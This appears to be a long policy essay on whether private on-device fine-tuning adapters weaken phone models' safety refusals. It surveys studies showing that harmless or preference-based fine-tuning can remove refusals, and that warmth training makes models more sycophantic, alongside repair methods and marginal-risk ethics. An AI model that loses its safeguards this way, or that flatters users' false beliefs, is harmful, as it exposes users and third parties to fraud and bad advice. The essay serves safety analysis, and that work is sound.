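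All three conditions are reasonably likely to hold for determined misusers, provided the phone's model has no special strength. It is doubtful that people who act on impulse know about open models or would find it easy to switch to them, so a platform maker cannot assume that all its customers would switch at the same rate as determined misusers.

A different condition applies to accidents, in which models behave in unintended ways. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of accidents stays the same only if weaker safeguards do not expose more people to that behavior. Their example is bad health advice, which is likely to do more harm as more people use the model that gives it. An owner who unknowingly weakens the model's refusals with an adapter adds to that exposure, regardless of which open-weight models other people could have downloaded.

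## The case that ordinary users could lose safeguards by accident

Suppose a phone owner who has never heard of open-weight models turns on a setting that makes the phone's model write in their style. Overnight, the phone trains an adapter on a few hundred of their old messages, and the next day's draft emails sound better. The model has also become less likely to decline harmful requests, but the owner doesn't notice because they have never made one.

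Without the setting, this person would have kept the model as shipped. Their substitution rate is close to zero, so the existence of open-weight models does not reduce the risk that the adapter adds. If the shipped model answers 3% of harmful requests and the adapted one answers 15% (invented figures), the adapter adds 12 percentage points whether or not open-weight models are available.

Losing safeguards by accident causes harm only if someone then asks the model for something harmful, such as malware. A child might borrow the phone, or the owner might be in distress, and the model might agree to a request it would once have refused. Some impulsive misuse could also follow, since a person who would never have bothered to remove a model's refusals may discover that they are already weaker.

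The argument also assumes that harmless training data can weaken refusals at all. Researchers have tested this many times, with conflicting results.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid interface, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has about 7 billion weights. Their harmless training data came from three public collections. Alpaca and Dolly pair ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images.

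After one pass through a dataset, each model received 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares that got a 5:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
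| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

Deliberate training on 100 harmful examples did much more damage, raising the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91.8%. Harmless data generally did more damage when each training step changed the weights more or used fewer examples. A platform maker that supplied the training button would choose these settings, so it could avoid the most damaging ones.

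Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) drew on these experiments in a 2024 policy brief to argue that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one. That would increase the risk for the owner with the draft emails, who was not exposed to the open model's risks before.

However, the experiments are only a rough guide to private adapters, because both models are several generations old and the Llama results come from retraining all the model's weights.

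### Later tests with adapters

Researchers have since tested LoRA on newer models, some of them small enough for a phone. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and tested the models on 440 harmful prompts. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the prompts under one seed and 82% under another.

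This may not show a loss of refusals. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to versions without that training, which would have had few refusals to lose.

Three of the same researchers then took part in a larger study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The team trained adapters for four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using harmless datasets that ranged from 2,201 multiple-choice science questions to 12,750 general instructions. By the end of training, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before. The two largest finished close to where they started, and Qwen-3-4B improved.

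*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial refusal loss in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Vishnubhotla's team, which also tested that model, saw harmful answers rise only from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on GSM8K. The choice of safety test may explain some of the disagreement. In the team's own results, the maths-trained model's rate of harmful answers fell well below the original on one test set and rose above it on another.

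Some of their most alarming figures resulted from errors by the automatic judge. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B started answering harmful questions with a single letter. The judge marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%.

Training a model for tone is closer to training it on a person's messages than training it on maths problems is, and it has weakened safeguards more. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters on 1,431 examples from a public collection of empathetic conversations, then counted how many of 300 harmful prompts each model complied with. The table shows their results beside those for maths. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

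| Study | Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 7,473 maths problems | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| | Qwen-3-4B | same | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | same | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| | Qwen-3-8B | same | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Cheung and Yang | SmolLM3-3B | 1,431 empathetic conversations | 36.7% | 59.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | same | 40.0% | 75.0% |
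| | Mistral-7B | same | 59.7% | 88.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | same | 94.3% | 89.7% |

The last model complied with nearly everything before training, so it had little left to lose.

Training on conversations with blunt, sceptical users had the opposite effect, lowering compliance in all four models, to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B. So a friendly dataset is not dangerous in itself, but its effect is hard to predict from its tone. A platform maker can't control what its customers write to their friends, though it could choose which of those messages the phone trains on.

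Personality in the data also seems to matter. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to play 95 characters, with one model per character. The average refusal rate on 520 harmful prompts fell from 98% to 75%. Villains caused larger drops than heroes, though few owners write like villains. When the researchers retrained all the weights of several models on ten of the characters, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell by about 22 percentage points across three tests, while Gemma-2-9B's fell by about 7. A platform maker therefore couldn't assume that another model's results would apply to its own.

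A phone's model might also learn from its owner's ratings through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Owners would probably mark down needless refusals. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that preference training cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of safe questions from 8.8% to 0.4%, but raised its compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 87%. An owner who only wanted fewer needless refusals could end up with an assistant that complies with most harmful requests.

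Models have also kept refusing harmful requests after training, sometimes more often than before. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion weights refused 82% of harmful requests before LoRA training on harmless data and 95% after it. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of harmless data varied so much across datasets and settings that they added harmful examples to get an effect consistent enough to study.

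Ordinary users could therefore lose safeguards by accident in some cases. This seems more likely with adapters that change a model's style than with those that teach it a task, but that comparison is based on only a few public datasets.

### Why harmless data might weaken refusals

Forgetting is the simplest explanation. An adapter trained on emails sees no examples of refusal, and the changes that improve the emails may disturb whatever in the model produces refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest this and a second explanation, that training only on helpful answers may upset the balance between helpfulness and caution that the developer set in post-training.

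Fraser and colleagues tested whether training itself weakened the safeguards, regardless of the data. They had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. After this, it was far less compliant with harmful prompts than after training on the original answers, so they attribute most of the effect to unfamiliar content or formatting. This is a concern for private adapters, because their purpose is to make a model write in a way that it otherwise wouldn't. However, Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier research in which lists, bullet points and maths weakened safeguards most, and most people's messages contain little of these.

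*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) cites evidence for a different explanation, that refusals fade faster when the new data resemble the developer's safety-training data. Both explanations could be right, since one compares the new text with the model's own writing and the other compares it with the safety examples. But they imply different precautions for a platform maker. If similarity to the safety data is the problem, the risky messages might be the ones about illness or despair, even if their style is ordinary.

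Other explanations are geometric. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these for the harmful prompts that the model answers, subtract the average for those it refuses, and treat the difference as a direction that represents compliance. A similar subtraction gives a direction for warmth. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is high, any training that makes the model warmer would also make it more compliant. Cheung and Yang found that training on their safer data aligned the two directions less, but they describe this evidence as exploratory.

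*RefusalGuard* is based on the idea that if refusals occupy one identifiable part of this geometry, a training method could protect that part. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that protecting one part would be enough. It compared pairs of adapters that differed only in whether their training had included safety examples. The changes that made a medical adapter and a legal adapter safe pointed in almost unrelated directions.

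In Vishnubhotla's experiments, harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the data and then decreased, and the researchers say they don't yet know why. If the model were simply forgetting its safety training, harmful answers should increase steadily. Fraser's team saw no such recovery. If the pattern is real, a phone that ended training early to save its battery might stop when harmful answers are most frequent.

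### Correcting an adapter on the device

An owner whose model has accidentally lost its refusals has no reason to resist restoring them. The phone could run a correction by itself before loading a new adapter, so the platform maker would never need to see the messages or the adapter.

Mixing safety examples into the owner's data is the obvious way to preserve safeguards, but it has worked only partly. Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to the Alpaca dataset and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. With 250 examples, the harmful-answer rate after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

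Zhao and colleagues changed the training method. Theirs finds the examples that a deliberately unsafe version of the model favours more than a version playing the character does. On those examples, it penalizes the model for departing from its original answers. When they retrained all of Llama-3-8B's weights this way, the average refusal rate on three tests was 87%, compared with 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95% before any fine-tuning. With LoRA, they report a loss of only about 1%.

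Other methods work on a finished adapter. The one that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose starts from two versions of the same model, one from before post-training and one from after:

V = W_aligned − W_base

V records how post-training moved the weights, and the method treats its main directions as a rough guide to safety. It splits the adapter's correction, BA, into four parts, depending on whether a part lies along those directions on its input side, its output side, both or neither. The part that fits on both sides stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the others by

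γ = 1 / (1 + λ)

where λ is the size of that part, measured by the sum of its squared entries, divided by a reference amount that depends mainly on the part that fits. If λ is 4, a fifth of the part remains. A small misfit therefore survives almost whole, while a large one shrinks a lot.

The calculation requires no examples or further training. A platform maker has both versions of its model, so it could compute the main directions once and send them to every phone.

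Marchenko Breneur's team tested the correction on adapters trained with 20,000 examples, of which 1,000 were harmful. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with harmful prompts from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the correction lowered it to 1.7%. The model's instruction-following score rose from 74% to 83% with training and fell to 79% after the correction, so it kept some of what it had learned. For Gemma-3-4B, the correction cut harmful answers from 49% to 1.4% without losing any of the gains from training. These adapters had learned from harmful data, so an adapter that weakened safeguards by accident might be easier to repair, but the team did not test that.

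Vishnubhotla's team tried an older correction, SafeLoRA, on adapters trained with harmless data. For Llama-3.1-8B and the maths problems, one version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, below the original model's rate, and accuracy hardly changed. The version that produced the fewest harmful answers, 2.5%, cut accuracy from 68% to 50%. With Qwen-3-8B and science questions, harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 6.6% in one version and to 9.7% in the other. SafeLoRA also helped very little with Llama-3.2-3B in Marchenko Breneur's experiments, where 62% of answers were still harmful. A platform maker would therefore have to test any correction on its own model.

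Arazzi and colleagues doubt that one set of directions can repair every adapter, so they train a separate network to turn the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safer one. Across several model families, harmful answers fell from about 70% to 13%, and the adapters kept about 88% of their specialist knowledge. The repair also worked on 12 of 14 adapters they downloaded from a public site. But they began with models that had not yet learned to refuse, so their experiments show that a repair can add refusals and don't show that harmless data can remove them.

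Safeguards can also be added through a second adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. It reduced the success rate of one set of prompts designed to get around refusals from 40% to 8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18% to under 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model lost more than 2% on tests of general ability. Mou's team applied the adapter to stock models, so it is unclear whether it would still work alongside another adapter that had learned an owner's habits.

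*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) describes a design for that combination. The provider prepares two adapters in advance. The first turns off the model's refusals while the user's own adapter is training, presumably so that the training itself is less likely to remove them. It is detached after training. The second strengthens refusals in the finished model. The user's training needs no extra safety data, which would suit a phone.

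If one of these methods proves reliable on personal data, the risk of accidents would be a reason to build that method into the product, and a much weaker reason to withhold private adapters.

### What a system filter would miss

A system filter like the one for Phi Silica, which looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, would limit some of the damage. In Qi's experiments, however, harmless training weakened some refusals more than others. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable, and Microsoft's filter has no category for any of them. The pattern may differ in newer models, but a filter could be least effective against the kinds of requests that a model is most likely to stop refusing by accident.

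An ordinary owner is unlikely to ask for malware and much more likely to ask about chest pain or whether they were right to quarrel with their sister. A model can do harm in answering such questions even if it refuses every request it should.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), at the Oxford Internet Institute, trained five models to sound warmer. The models became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the training answers, which were to use reassurance, caring language and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. So the researchers were not trying to teach the models anything false. The effect was worse when users expressed vulnerability, which is when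 people may most want a warm reply.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a medical example. Most models will say that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might treat it as a fascinating possibility. A filter for hate, sex, violence and self-harm would not block that answer. A test that counted refusals would also miss it, because the right response was to correct the claim rather than refuse.

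The filter might catch explicit instructions for self-harm but miss a gentle reply that agrees with everything a despairing person believes about themselves. Cheung and Yang point to lawsuits in late 2025 which alleged that ChatGPT's accommodating answers had encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's developer had trained the product and could monitor it. With a private adapter, the owner might be the only person able to notice that the answers had changed, and might just think the model had become kinder.

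Cheung and Yang also trained models on two versions of 1,000 mental-health conversations. They rewrote one version only to make it warmer. In the other, the users were more combative and the assistant was warm but calming. The second version led to fewer harmful answers from all four models, so a supportive tone need not make a model less safe. An adapter trained on whatever is on someone's phone would not benefit from such careful rewriting.

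These harms are the best reason to take the accidental case seriously, since they require no bad intent. But some of them would occur without adapters. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that store facts about a user and consult them before answering, with no further training. Harmless memories made the assistants more likely to treat a harmful request as legitimate, and their safety fell substantially. Part of the test data was synthetic, and the harmful questions were not part of longer conversations. Still, a platform maker that replaced private adapters with a memory feature might keep part of the risk.

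### What nobody has measured on real owners' adapters

None of these studies trained an adapter on one real person's messages and then checked how this affected the model's refusals. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) develops adapters for individual users, but its experiments use anonymized benchmark data. It warns that personalization may amplify a wrong guess about what someone wants, and it advises developers to let users fall back on the ordinary model. Its experiments do not address how often such a wrong guess would lead to a harmful answer.

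The existing results may not carry over, partly because a phone might have only a few hundred useful records, while most of the adapters above learned from thousands. Less data may not mean less damage, though, since *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. But some of those findings came from searches for the most damaging examples, and an owner's messages would be a more random selection.

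These experiments usually measured a single round of training, but a phone would probably retrain its adapter as new messages arrived, perhaps for years. Each round might weaken the safeguards a little more, or the next platform update might undo the loss by requiring a fresh adapter.

Researchers could answer some of this now by asking volunteers to train Phi Silica adapters on their own messages through Microsoft's cloud service. The volunteers could then run a standard set of harmful prompts on their PCs with and without the adapter, at the filter's strictest and loosest settings. They could add ordinary health questions and false claims to test for flattery. They would need to share only the scores with the researchers.

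It would be harder to find out how often owners ask questions that the adapted model answers worse than the original would have, and what they do next. Researchers would need records of everyday use, and Google's AICore, for one, keeps none.

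## The case that the comparison is the wrong test

Both cases so far measure risk by comparing a world with private adapters to one without them. Some critics of AI companies think this is the wrong way to judge a product. They argue that small increases in risk add up while everyone looks only at the latest one, and that "someone else would have done it" is usually a poor excuse for helping to cause harm. These critics were writing about the most advanced AI models, which could do far more damage than a phone's model, so their objections may not fully apply here.

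### How small increases add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, separates two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. The paper warns that if developers shift to post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

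Suppose ten companies each release one model a month, and every release raises the total risk of some harm by 1% over its level just before. Each company has a rule against releases that raise the risk by more than 5%. With a post-AI baseline, no release ever breaks the rule. But after n releases the risk has grown by a factor of

1.01ⁿ

After one month (n = 10) the risk is 10.5% higher, and after a year (n = 120) it is 3.3 times its starting level. If the baseline had been fixed at the start, the fifth release would have broken the rule, because 1.01⁵ is about 1.051.

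A single company can do the same thing by taking smaller steps. A release that adds 10% breaks the 5% rule, but two releases that add 4.9% each do not, and the total added risk is about the same. This point and the figure of ten companies adding 1% each both come from *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay in AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, The Real AI.

The industry knows about the problem, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". The Forum, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. However, it also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline, because careful companies would fall behind if others ignored the standard, and threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. In mid-2025 Anthropic combined the two approaches. It used a fixed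 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model and considered competitors when it chose safeguards.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that new safety practices for advanced AI may undermine established risk management. Normally, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then analyses the risk, then reduces it until it meets the criteria. A post-AI baseline disrupts this order because the acceptable level of risk depends on what other companies have already released.

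A platform maker may even change the baseline itself by releasing new open models. Google, for example, bases Gemini Nano 4 on its open-weight Gemma 4. If Google compared each new closed model with the open model it was based on, it would probably find little difference, however capable both had become. An argument that justified private adapters in 2026 would then justify them again in 2030 for a much stronger model, without anyone having decided that the stronger model was safe to retrain.

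The cumulative objection depends on each product adding some harm. If everyone who misused a private adapter would otherwise have misused an open-weight model, the platforms would add none, however many there were. But if 95% of the harmful results would have happened anyway with open-weight models, 1,000 such results on each of three platforms would include 150 extra cases, 50 from each company.

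### Both baselines on a 3-billion-weight model

Suppose a platform maker allows private adapters on a model with 3 billion weights, and a fraudster wants messages that seem to come from a victim's employer. Writing by hand, the fraudster produces a convincing message 20% of the time. The model as shipped raises this to 50%, because it will write a polite payroll reminder for anyone who hides the purpose. A private adapter that removes the refusals raises it to 60%, and an open-weight model would manage 61%. (All these figures are invented.)

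| Baseline | Success in the baseline | Added by the adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI: writing by hand | 20% | 40 points |
| No personalization: the model as shipped | 50% | 10 points |
| Post-AI: an open-weight model | 61% | −1 point |

So a pre-AI baseline can show a lot of added risk even for a small model. But 30 of the 40 points come from the model that was already on the phone. This baseline is reasonable for deciding whether to put language models on phones at all, but it exaggerates the risk private adapters would add.

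The baseline's date also matters, because "2023-level technology" already includes Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model whose refusals researchers weakened that same year. Someone who wants a baseline without open-weight models would have to choose an earlier date and state it.

Even compared with having no language model at all, a fine-tuned on-device model might add little risk of the gravest harms, such as biological weapons. A model this small can store much less specialist knowledge than the largest ones, and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. This is a guess about a typical small model. The platform maker could test it by asking volunteers to plan a harmless task of similar difficulty, giving some only a search engine and others the fine-tuned model as well, and comparing how well they do.

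Compared with the pre-AI baseline, the added risk is probably greatest in ordinary conversation. A search engine could lead a despairing person to a bad web page, but it could not talk to them for hours at night and agree with everything they said about themselves. A language model can, and an adapter that makes it warmer could increase the risk, whatever open-weight models can do.

On these estimates, the cumulative objection is a weak reason to forbid private adapters on today's small models, but a better reason not to treat one favourable comparison as permanently decisive. The platform maker could choose a set of harmful tasks now, test its model on them with the refusals removed, and set a score at which it would stop allowing adapters it cannot examine. That score would not change as open-weight models improved. This would fit the ICML paper's advice that developers prepare to reduce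 total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

### The second unsafe laboratory

Krueger also has a moral objection. He imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own carelessness acceptable. He allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's lives at risk. He also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because he thinks the developers ought to be agreeing not to build such systems.

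Most people would share his verdict on the laboratory, but the example doesn't really test the substitution argument, because anyone who calculated the marginal risk would also condemn the second laboratory. It raises the chance of at least one pandemic within a year from 11.4% to 21.4%.

A closer parallel to private adapters is a laboratory that does an experiment its neighbour would otherwise have done the same afternoon, with equally bad security. The number of dangerous experiments would stay the same. Many people would still think less of the laboratory, but they could no longer say that it had made a pandemic more likely.

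One commenter on the essay gave an example of this overlapping kind of risk. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made its system safe, and a safe system prevents later disasters. The chance of catastrophe is

(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The commenter used this to correct Krueger's rough estimate that one developer among three to ten contributes between a third and a tenth of the total. Krueger accepted the correction, and a footnote in the essay explains that the risks overlap, that they are correlated because developers use similar technology, and that more developers may mean fiercer competition.

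The commenter's figures also support Krueger's argument. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two. Those contributions sum to less than 9 points, while the total risk is over 89, so if each developer counts only its own contribution, nobody is responsible for the rest. A comment in the same discussion made the related point that such calculations leave out the possibility of coordination.

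Another commenter objected that nobody defends building advanced AI this way, and that people build it because they expect their own contribution to improve the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was attacking the official use of marginal risk, not anyone's private reasons. A platform maker could make a claim like the commenter's if its filter kept some people away from less protected models. It would then need more evidence, because it would be arguing that its product does good rather than that it changes nothing.

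### Bandits, torturers and a weapons scientist

Philosophers have argued about such excuses for decades. Glover (2003) distinguishes between admitting that one's action makes a difference but considering it too small to matter, and claiming that it makes no difference at all. The work cited is *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*.

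Glover argues against the claim that a difference is too small to matter by imagining a village where 100 people are eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's meal. A week later the bandits want to do it again but have moral doubts. This time each villager has a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

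Glover concludes that a tiny harm counts as a fraction of the harm it contributes to, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If 100 similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act has caused a hundredth of it. Suppose private adapters on ten brands of phone together led to 1,000 extra frauds a year, though each brand's share was too small to stand out from the ordinary variation in crime. Under Glover's principle, each brand would be responsible for 100 of those frauds, assuming equal shares.

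The principle has a limit, because whether a small contribution matters can depend on what other people do. Glover discusses someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage, when everyone is supposed to save electricity. The power cuts last noticeably longer if many people do this, but nobody will notice if only one person does, and Glover is inclined to count that act as harmless.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a grimmer version. Each of a thousand torturers used to torture one victim by turning the switch on a machine a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could feel, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argues that the torturers still act wrongly,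 because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

These cases are awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) explains that consequentialists can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, so they seem unable to condemn acts that are harmless individually but disastrous together. Parfit's answer is to look at what the group does.

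It is less clear which group a platform maker belongs to. The pain would stop if all the torturers stopped, but if every platform maker withheld private adapters, determined misusers would still have the open-weight models already on their computers. Platform makers could together prevent harm only where open-weight models don't supply the same thing. That includes the accidental cases and may include stronger models that nobody has published yet.

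The determined misuser is therefore closer to Glover's other example, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes the research did not exist, but knows that an equally good candidate would otherwise take the job. People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover finds this unhelpful because the scientist's policy is to take such jobs only when somebody equally qualified would otherwise do so, and if everyone followed that policy, the amount of weapons research would not change.

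Glover thinks side effects are a more promising place to look. Refusing might free the scientist to do something useful and to campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. It might also make such research less respectable among colleagues. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more.

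Side effects could matter more for a platform maker than for the scientist. Glover notes that a dissenter as famous as Bertrand Russell can have great influence, while most people attract little attention. There are few platform makers, and their choices are public. If one let owners train adapters without checks, the others could cite that as a reason to drop their own checks, and phones whose models don't reliably refuse harmful requests might come to seem normal. The evidence for such a spiral is thin so far. In 2026 Apple dropped adapters, while Microsoft made them a regular feature.

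If the side effects are too weak to change the conclusion, Glover accepts the scientist's excuse. He considers an alternative from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, even dominate it, but not through me. Glover objects that other people may be harmed when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, he kills nobody, but the soldiers shoot all twenty.

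Williams denied that the answer was obvious, but he did not say that the visitor should refuse. He argued that someone who treats their horror at the offer as just an unpleasant feeling loses part of their integrity. Glover replies that people can examine such feelings and decide that some are mistaken. Parfit describes a similar defence of judging by results. Someone who relieves suffering out of sympathy seems better than someone who does it to feel virtuous.

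Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, criticizes Glover's treatment of fairness. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping push a car, because the others must push harder, but not unfair to skip voting in an election that one's party will win anyway. According to the notes, people who care about fairness may object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. Two platform makers that pay to check adapters might likewise object to a third that skips the checks but relies on the good reputation they have earned for such products.

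### How far the replies go

If critics give up comparisons, they need an absolute limit on risk, but they can also set a floor below which risks are accepted. Without a floor, a platform maker could object that the limit might forbid trivial risks. Word processors help fraudsters too, for example, and nobody wants to ban them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of British nuclear regulation, in which a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

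With a similar floor, private adapters on a small model might be acceptable without any comparison to open-weight models. The company would still have to decide whether to limit each owner's risk or the total number of people harmed. If 100 million owners trained adapters and one in a million were seriously harmed each year as a result, each owner's risk would be tiny, but 100 people would be harmed every year. Some industries also set stricter limits near vulnerable people, as American oil and gas facilities must do around schools and hospitals. Similarly, a platform maker could keep private adapters off children's phones.

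The same paper mentions consent as another possible ground for accepting a risk. An owner could knowingly accept worse health advice in exchange for a friendlier assistant. But the owner could not consent on behalf of people who receive fraudulent messages, so the company would need another justification for the risk to them.

The complaint about trivial risks isn't persuasive when a model is dangerous. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people would have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Dividing the risk among several suppliers doesn't help much, because a third or a tenth of an unacceptable risk may still be unacceptable, as Krueger points out about human extinction.

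Withholding a useful tool also has downsides, mainly that people who would never set up an open-weight model would lose private personalization. For a small model, this loss could outweigh the few harms a ban would prevent. But if a model posed a real chance of mass deaths, benefits such as better draft emails would not outweigh it, especially if the company could offer much the same help with adapters it had trained and tested itself.

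One blunt reply is that a ban protects no one if it changes no outcome. Glover's reasoning supports this reply for determined misusers of a small model, provided the side effects are minor. Even if the company dislikes being involved, a fraudster's victims gain nothing when the fraudster uses a different model. A ban on these grounds would be harder to defend than the visitor's refusal to shoot, because the ban also takes something from owners who have done nothing wrong.

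The reply fails for owners who lose safeguards by accident, because a ban, or a correction that runs on the phone, would change what happens to them. In an example from Parfit, someone can try either to talk a dying man out of committing a murder or to rescue someone else from a forest fire, and the rescue is slightly more likely to succeed. Many people would choose the rescue, even though stopping the murder would prevent a serious wrong as well as a death. Similarly, a platform maker should probably start by repairing accidental damage to safeguards if that would protect more people than obstructing fraudsters.

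The reply also fails for a dangerous model if no open-weight model can do the same thing, because the ban would then remove a real opportunity for harm. Even if one or two equivalents existed, each extra supplier might reach people the others had not, and developers might still be able to agree to stop. If each developer waited for the others to stop first, they could all keep saying that their own restraint would make no difference.

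## Whether the closed model can do more than an open one

Withholding private adapters from people determined to misuse a model prevents harm only if the phone's model can do something that the open-weight models available to them cannot. No published comparison appears to show such an advantage. Google's closed on-device model is closely related to one that anyone can download, and in 2025 Apple's performed about as well as open models of its size. Apple's newest and largest on-device model is harder to judge because Apple has not compared it with open ones.

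A slightly better closed model would not necessarily be more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Small open and closed models can already write a plausible email from a fake employer, so a fraudster would gain little from smoother prose. If neither can plan a complicated attack, a small difference in planning ability hardly matters. The closed model offers an advantage only on harmful tasks where it usually succeeds and the open one usually fails.

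### Apple's models in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion weights. Human graders compared its answers with those of open models on tasks such as summarizing, coding and maths. Apple (2025) reported that its model did better than the slightly larger Qwen-2.5-3B in all the languages tested, and about as well as Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B in English. On questions about images, it beat two open models of similar size and roughly matched Gemma. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in one of these image comparisons graders preferred Apple's answers to those of Qwen2.5-VL-3B more than 50% of the time and judged them worse 27% of the time. Apple updated its charts that July, so its final figures may differ.

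Apple had compressed the model to 2 bits per weight with little loss of quality. Its score fell by about 4.6% on a set of multilingual maths problems and rose by 1.5% on a general knowledge exam. Someone misusing a model in 2025 could therefore have expected about the same quality from Apple's model as from an open one, although none of these tests involved harmful tasks.

Apple replaced that model in June 2026 with two new ones. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, again has 3 billion weights. Apple reports that graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%, and had no preference on the rest. Open models also improved during that year, so this comparison doesn't show whether Apple gained on them.

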